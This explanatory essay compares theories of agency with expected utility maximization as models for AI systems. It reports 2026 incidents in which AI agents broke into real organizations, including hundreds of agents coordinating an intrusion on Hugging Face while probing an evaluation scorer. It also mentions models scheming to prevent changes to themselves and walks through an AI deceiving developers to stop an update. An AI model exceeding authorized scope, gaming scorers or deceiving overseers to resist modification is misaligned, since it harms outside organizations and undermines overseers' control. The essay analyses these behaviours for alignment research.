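Current systems complete long practical tasks that no formal theory specifies. The evaluation organization METR measures this ability with a time horizon. A model's horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at it in 50% of attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably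 measure anything longer.

A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, and its horizon for reliable success is much shorter. The test tasks are mostly in software and have results that can be scored, whereas much ordinary work depends on knowing an employer's habits or noticing that a request has changed. Even so, a 16-hour task takes a person about two working days, and nobody has written a utility function, reward machine or logical formula that captures everything a good programmer would take for granted in such a task. The model works from instructions in English and what it learned in training. The difficulty of specifying a task in a formal theory is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI system can do it.

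Owners want systems to stay within their authorized limits as well as finish tasks, but several systems exceeded those limits in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured security tests. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

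These agents were highly capable, and most were taking security tests that called for breaking into something, so we can't infer from them how often an agent exceeds its limits in an office or a kitchen. But the cases show that an agent can be skilled enough for a long task and still not respect the limits it was given. Penalties for side effects and the shutdown proposals are meant to prevent this.

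The cases also don't fit neatly into either picture of how systems fail. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face and coordinated over an unauthorized message board. That is too organized to be scattered error. Yet METR also found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This looks more like reward-seeking than a fixed plan for the outside world, though behaviour in a single incident can't show whether the agents valued a high score for itself.

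## Rival theories and what each can express

Utility functions fit today's AI systems only loosely, so it makes sense to look at theories of agency that start instead from predictions, groups of smaller agents, or social standards. For each theory, we can ask what it can express that expected utility expresses badly, and whether it determines what the agent will do.

### Preferences as predictions

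Active inference comes from neuroscience. According to *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (2015), Karl Friston gave this name to a process in which an agent draws conclusions about the world and acts to change it, both to minimize one quantity from information theory. Instead of a reward function, the agent has what *Active inference* (2019) describes as prior beliefs about preferred outcomes. Such a robot starts out expecting the tub to be full and acts to make that expectation true.

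The quantity that guides its choices is the expected free energy, G. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, gives this formula for an agent that can see the state of the world:

G(a) = Σ[s] P(s|a)·log(P(s|a)/P*(s))

Here P(s|a) is the probability of ending up in state s after action a, and P*(s) is the probability of s in the agent's preferred distribution. The sum is the KL divergence from the last section, and it is zero when the two distributions match. The agent picks the action with the lowest G.

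Suppose the preferred distribution gives "the tub is full" a probability of 99%. As before, the robot starts out 90% sure of success, and each check cuts its remaining doubt to a tenth of what it was.

| Plan | Probability that the tub is full | G |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 90% | 0.144 |
| One check | 99% | 0 |
| Two checks | 99.9% | 0.007 |
| Three checks | 99.99% | 0.009 |

The robot checks once and stops. An expected utility maximizer that wants a full tub can't have this goal, because it always prefers a higher chance of a full tub. But the goal can look foolish if, for example, a new plug makes success certain. G would then be 0.01, and the robot would prefer a plan that failed one time in a hundred.

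The preferred distribution also has to cover everything else the owner cares about. If the designer takes it from a record of ordinary evenings, a barricaded bathroom will have a tiny preferred probability, so any plan that leads to one will have a high G. The designer has to find a good preferred distribution, just as a quantilizer's designer has to find a good trusted distribution.

### Whether expected utility is a special case

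When the agent can't see the state directly, G has a second part:

G(a) = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the divergence we just calculated. Ambiguity is how uncertain observations would be even if the agent knew the state. A fogged camera makes ambiguity high, so the robot has a reason to wipe the lens. Under some extra assumptions, we can rewrite G so that it rewards the agent for information and for preferred observations. According to *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), removing the reward for information leaves expected utility, which would make expected utility theory a special case of active inference.

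Kuhn tests this claim on a T-shaped maze that supporters use as an illustration. One arm contains a reward of 1, the other a penalty of 1, and a cue at the bottom shows which is which. The agent has two moves. If it can't leave an arm after entering it, an expected utility maximizer reads the cue first, because doing so is worth 1 and guessing is worth 0.5·1 − 0.5·1 = 0. AIXI likewise tried the unknown lever when it had enough pulls left. Supporters, however, reported that a maximizer is indifferent to the cue and does badly.

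In another version, the agent can leave the wrong arm. Guessing then yields a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, and reading the cue yields 1. A maximizer whose utility equals the reward is indifferent between the two. One whose utility is the square root of the reward prefers the cue, because its expected utility is 1 from reading the cue and 0.5·√2 ≈ 0.71 from guessing.

Kuhn also gives an example in which active inference does less well. A paraglider can try to climb a mountain 1 km high, with a 60% chance of success, or one 1.5 km high, with a 40% chance. If she fails, she lands in a chasm at height 0. Both attempts average 0.6 km. With a preferred distribution proportional to exp(height), G is the same for both, so an active inference agent is indifferent between them. A cautious maximizer with a square-root utility scores the lower mountain at 0.6 and the higher one at 0.49, so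 it chooses the lower one.

We could make the active inference agent cautious too by changing its preferred distribution. Kuhn doubts that this fits the philosophy behind active inference, which is to explain behaviour by physical principles rather than by each agent's tastes. If we allow it, a designer has to specify much the same thing under both theories. In the more technical terms of *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020), one needs a utility function and the other a reference function.

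The theories come even closer if we limit how much an expected utility maximizer can deliberate. Kuhn has it maximize

expected utility − (1/β) · KL divergence from its starting beliefs

which has the same form as the penalized objective for training language models. When the agent sees the state, Kuhn derives the same best actions as in active inference. When it doesn't, the two objectives differ by a term for the uncertainty of its observations. The derivation assumes that the preferred distribution doesn't depend on the action, and the agents agree only if they have the same preferred distribution.

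The foundations of active inference are not fully settled. Researchers use four formulations of expected free energy, and *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) reports that nobody has justified the one definition from which all four follow. Supporters derive the theory from a principle that agents must minimize variational free energy, a related quantity that concerns how well an agent's model fits its observations. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that we can't claim that minimizing one quantity also minimizes the other unless expected free energy is the expectation of variational free energy.

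A common objection is that active inference can redescribe any behaviour. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls expected free energy (G) "a fairly universal objective function" and reports fairly lifelike behaviour "given a suitable generative model", meaning a model of how the agent's observations come about. But we can choose the preferences to suit the behaviour. For any policy, we can set the preferred distribution over histories to the one that policy produces. G is then zero, so the policy is optimal. We can likewise choose a utility function over histories that makes any policy optimal. Active inference determines what an agent will do only after someone has specified its model and preferences.

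### An economy as an agent

The other theories give up the idea that an agent must have one set of preferences. An economy is a good test case because it allocates resources, solves problems and gets better at both, yet the people in it want different things. Anna Salamon (2024), in *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, uses it as a possible example of a powerful optimizer that isn't an expected utility maximizer, and credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant.

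Suppose a town auctions a plot of land. Dana has £100 and wants to build a library on it, and Emil has £80 and wants a football pitch. Each will bid everything they have. If there is no risk of a flood, Dana wins and the town gets a library.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the river will flood and make the plot useless. Dana lives by the river, so she spends £40 protecting her house before anyone knows whether it will flood. If the river doesn't flood, she has only £60 left, so Emil wins the auction and the town gets a football pitch.

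The independence axiom says that if a town prefers a library to a football pitch, it should also prefer a 90% chance of a library to a 90% chance of a pitch when the other 10% is the same flood. The town can violate this even if Dana and Emil are both perfect expected utility maximizers. If Dana, who favours the library, has prepared for a wet year, she has less influence in a dry one, and the town may switch to the pitch. A weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights would have kept the library, but in an economy the weights depend on wealth, and wealth depends on what people have prepared for.

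The economy can therefore show a pattern of choices that no fixed utility function over these outcomes can express. Predicting its choices is harder, because we need to know everyone's wealth, beliefs and aims, and the rules they trade under.

### Markets and votes inside one mind

Richard Ngo's theory of coalitional agency, which he proposed in March 2025, applies a similar idea to a single mind, which it treats as a coalition of subagents with their own beliefs and goals. They form shared predictions through a prediction market, choose actions by auction, and settle the coalition's values by voting.

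The household robot could have one subagent that cares about the bath and another that cares about the floor. If the first puts the chance that the plug will leak at 5% and the second puts it at 30%, the second could pay the first perhaps 15p for a ticket worth £1 if the plug leaks. Whichever is wrong more often will lose money over time, and with it some influence over the robot's predictions. This is much like the market in logical induction.

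Suppose that as the water nears the brim, the bath subagent bids 4 to keep the tap running and the floor subagent bids 6 to close it. The tap closes, and no designer had to decide in advance how to weigh bathwater against floor damage. If the winner pays the loser's bid, neither subagent gains in that auction by misstating what the action is worth to it.

This makes it easy to describe an agent whose aims conflict or whose priorities shift. But what the robot does depends on how much money each subagent starts with, what it may bid on, and who gets a vote. If the bath subagent had enough money, the robot would flood the flat. Voting can also produce cycles, as it did for the three directors. The mathematics of markets and auctions is well developed, but Ngo's combination of them with voting is still a sketch, with no theorem that such a coalition would hold together or do better than a maximizer.

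### The same kind of agent at every level

Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, asks for a general theory of agents made of other agents, such as companies made of departments and departments made of people. He counts a group as an agent if it is useful to predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. A company usually passes this test and a random crowd usually doesn't. He wants a formalism that meets three conditions:

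- It has the same type of object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
- It can describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains power at the expense of its parts.
- Its objects represent intentions, such as beliefs and goals.

He knows of no formalism that meets all three. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, for instance, are better at representing actions than beliefs or goals. He is drawn to active inference because it describes nearly everything as a belief and lets predictions and control flow both up and down. A company could then have beliefs about its employees and a goal of making them more loyal.

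Kulveit's ultimate test is whether the theory can express a concept like kindness. Some people suppress the parts of themselves that get in the way, while others look for arrangements that suit all their desires. He wants a theory that can express this difference, partly because training may leave an AI system with separate parts that track helpfulness, harmlessness and other aims. A utility function for the whole system describes what the system chooses, but not how it treats its parts.

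One reader of the essay offered a toy model of when a group has a collective intention. A decision counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and utilities makes it the single best option. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both flip. Each flip can be intentional. For example, if a player wants to match the other and believes the other will foresee any definite choice and do the opposite, flipping is her best option because it lets her match half the time. But in this model the players have no intention as a pair, because their two flips are a random mixture of definite pairs of choices, and no utility function over the pair's results makes such a mixture the single best option.

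The reader called the model extremely simplistic and wasn't fully convinced that hierarchy is the right way to look at the problem. The model does at least make the question precise. Kulveit's conditions specify a theory that doesn't exist yet, so we can't use them to predict what any agent will do.

### Whether several kinds of mind are stable

Language models sometimes behave like maximizers, for example by scheming to prevent changes to themselves. Salamon asks whether nearly any mind would behave this way once it was smart enough, or whether the models are imitating our predictions about them. People may do something similar when they learn about expected utility and take it as a model for how to think. Minds may also only look like maximizers up close, as a small patch of a sphere looks flat.

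She guesses that several simple mathematical patterns for a mind exist, each of which strengthens itself for a while in minds that adopt it, and that expected utility maximization is only one of them. She says she doesn't know, and that she would want a demonstration of other patterns that minds settle into.

The economy is only a possible example, because Salamon knows of no mathematics that explains how it could protect its integrity against armies, thieves, or people trying to take over its central bank. She knows of none for a maximizer either. Part of its processor might start to pursue new goals, like a cancer in a body, and the usual theorems assume that this doesn't happen. She adds that other stable kinds of mind could also be deadly to us if they became powerful.

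In a reply, Steven Byrnes suggests asking how much a mind cares about the future. A smart mind must care about it to some extent, but he thinks a wish to follow norms or be helpful can be just as stable, since an agent that cares about something has a reason not to remove that concern. He worries that, all else being equal, agents that care only about the distant future will have more influence over it than agents that also care about other things.

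Another comment in the discussion questions whether such agents would win. A mind that cares only about one branch of mathematics might advance that branch faster by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, because supervising them closely would take too much effort. Its successors would then have broader interests than it did. None of this has been proved, and the question remains open.

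### Standards for a role

The robot's owner stated a preference about the tub and left everything else unsaid. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that preferences are the wrong starting point. They reject four common assumptions:

- people approximately maximize the satisfaction of their preferences;
- a rational agent maximizes expected utility;
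- an AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences;
- an AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Behaviour doesn't reveal preferences by itself. If the owner fills the tub every evening, she may like baths and be good at getting what she likes, or she may hate baths and be consistently bad at avoiding them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simple explanations can't rule out absurd ones like the second.

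People also work out many of their preferences from reasons and values as they go. A commenter on Salamon's essay gives the example of designing a vase. It should be strong, light, cheap and beautiful, but a designer may not know how much strength she would give up for beauty until she has held several vases. If she wrote a formula beforehand, she would be guessing at these trade-offs.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone it affects should help negotiate those standards. A household robot, for example, might be held to the standard of a good housekeeper, who turns off the tap and doesn't read the owner's letters. They still consider reward functions useful for narrow tasks where people are willing to measure everything on one scale.

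This standard covers much that the tub's utility function left out, but it doesn't settle what a housekeeper should do when the owner's instructions conflict with a guest's safety, or when the people negotiating the standard disagree. Individual parts of the programme have formal versions, such as reward machines and partial rankings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their work as a critical review and a research agenda, and say they don't aim to argue decisively for any one thesis.

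### Asking what is appropriate

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers and others, gives a more definite account of how an agent could follow such standards. It models a person as an actor with something like a language model in the brain.

1. It receives an observation as text.
2. It adds relevant memories, and answers to questions it puts to itself, such as "what kind of situation is this?"
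3. It turns all this into a prompt that asks what the person does next.
4. A pattern-completion network, p, predicts the answer, and the actor carries it out.
5. It stores the whole episode in memory.

In one example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the network predicts that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. If there is a plate instead of a banana, she doesn't need to remember that plates are inedible, because the network already contains that knowledge. A designer using a utility function would have to include it somehow.

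In this theory, an actor mainly asks, "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" It can also list its options, work out their consequences and choose the one with the highest expected value, but it does so because it has learned that this is the appropriate way to decide such things. Rationality is then one norm among others, and professions can differ in what they count as a good reason.

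An earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), defines norms in terms of conventions and sanctions. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. A sanction is anything that conveys social approval or disapproval, from a frown to a prison sentence. A behaviour is a norm if a convention shared among strangers encourages it, or discourages its opposite, through sanctions.

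The earlier paper also revisits a cleaning robot that AI safety researchers discussed in 2016. The robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put stray phones aside, and it seemed very hard to write a reward function that covered all such common-sense limits. Leibo and colleagues reply that a language model can already identify which objects probably belong to someone, so we can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. They expect it to fail by forgetting its role, for example when a user tricks it.

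This is a strong answer to the problem of stating the task but a weaker guarantee about behaviour, because a network can learn what is appropriate and still do something else. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had presumably learned that companies don't want strangers in their systems. Developers now train such agents at length to earn reward as well as to imitate people.

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory explains the same facts about norms as rational choice theories, and is simpler because nobody has to specify payoffs by hand. But it requires a network trained on a vast amount of human writing, which is a large assumption. The actor model is fully defined, but its predictions come from running the network, not from a theorem about what appropriate agents do. Leibo and colleagues suggest one way such a network could learn from experience, and leave the choice of method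 to future empirical work.

### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Peli Grietzer argues in The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* that rational people don't have goals at all, and instead take part in practices such as mathematics, friendship or art. A practice is a network of actions, habits of action, standards for judging actions, and resources. In the kind he has in mind, actions that score well by the practice's standards reliably lead to more such actions.

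Grietzer's main example is mathematics, as Terence Tao describes it. Tao lists many qualities of good mathematics, such as elegant proofs and strong theorems, and observes that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to work with others. He adds that the best work belongs to a larger story that generates further discoveries. Grietzer concludes that a mathematician advances mathematics by doing excellent mathematics, and not by bribing journal editors or spreading propaganda for her theorems. She isn't just trying to produce a quantity of good mathematics by any means that works. Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly".

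The formula works only if, among x-like actions, doing x well is close to the best way to bring about more x. Grietzer admits exceptions. If a billionaire promised 100 billion dollars for research once a famous mathematician did some long division by hand, that dull calculation would be the most useful piece of mathematics.

He extends the idea to qualities that can accompany any activity, such as kindness, honesty and corrigibility. For these, he suggests that an agent add two utilities, one for the quality of its present action and one for the expected quality of all its future actions. Both have upper limits, and the second limit is lower.

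Suppose these limits are 10 and 3, and an AI system learns that its developers are planning an update that might make it less corrigible.

| Action | Present corrigibility | Future corrigibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive the developers to stop the update | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Tell them about the risk and let them decide | 10 | 1 | 11 |

An agent that maximized its lifetime total of corrigible acts might deceive its overseers, because one bad act could protect thousands of good ones. Grietzer argues that corrigibility is therefore brittle as a goal, and that it is weak as a list of prohibitions because a capable system may find ways around them. If corrigibility were a practice, the agent would actively cultivate it, but only by corrigible means. Under Grietzer's rule, the future can never outweigh more than 3 points of present corrigibility.

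The rule is still a sum of utilities, and Grietzer concedes that a utility function can describe a practice, as it can any policy, though he thinks the function would look unnatural. His proposal is better understood as a claim about which utility functions are sensible and easy to learn. Oddly, because each action counts most at the moment the agent takes it, the agent may accept in advance a lapse that it would refuse to commit when the time came.

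The boundaries of a practice are also unclear. Opening a programming tool seems to be part of doing mathematics, and taking over the Earth for its computing power doesn't, but Grietzer has no exact rule that separates them. He hopes that supporting practices, such as finding resources for mathematicians, will have standards of their own, and that kindness and honesty will restrain them all. A commenter on the LessWrong post *aligning to virtues* asks whom an agent should be kind to under such proposals, and what it owes a duty to. The answers would have to be in the scores, which someone has to supply.

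Grietzer's appendix describes what training would require. Developers would need a reward model whose ratings of a quality such as kindness generalize to new actions and improve as the trained system gets better at judging them. Kind actions would have to build up the resources that later kind actions need, and the system would have to be able to become more capable without becoming less kind. The essay gives neither an algorithm that meets these conditions nor an experiment. Developers would have to test whether corrigible actions reliably lead to more corrigibility in a trained system.
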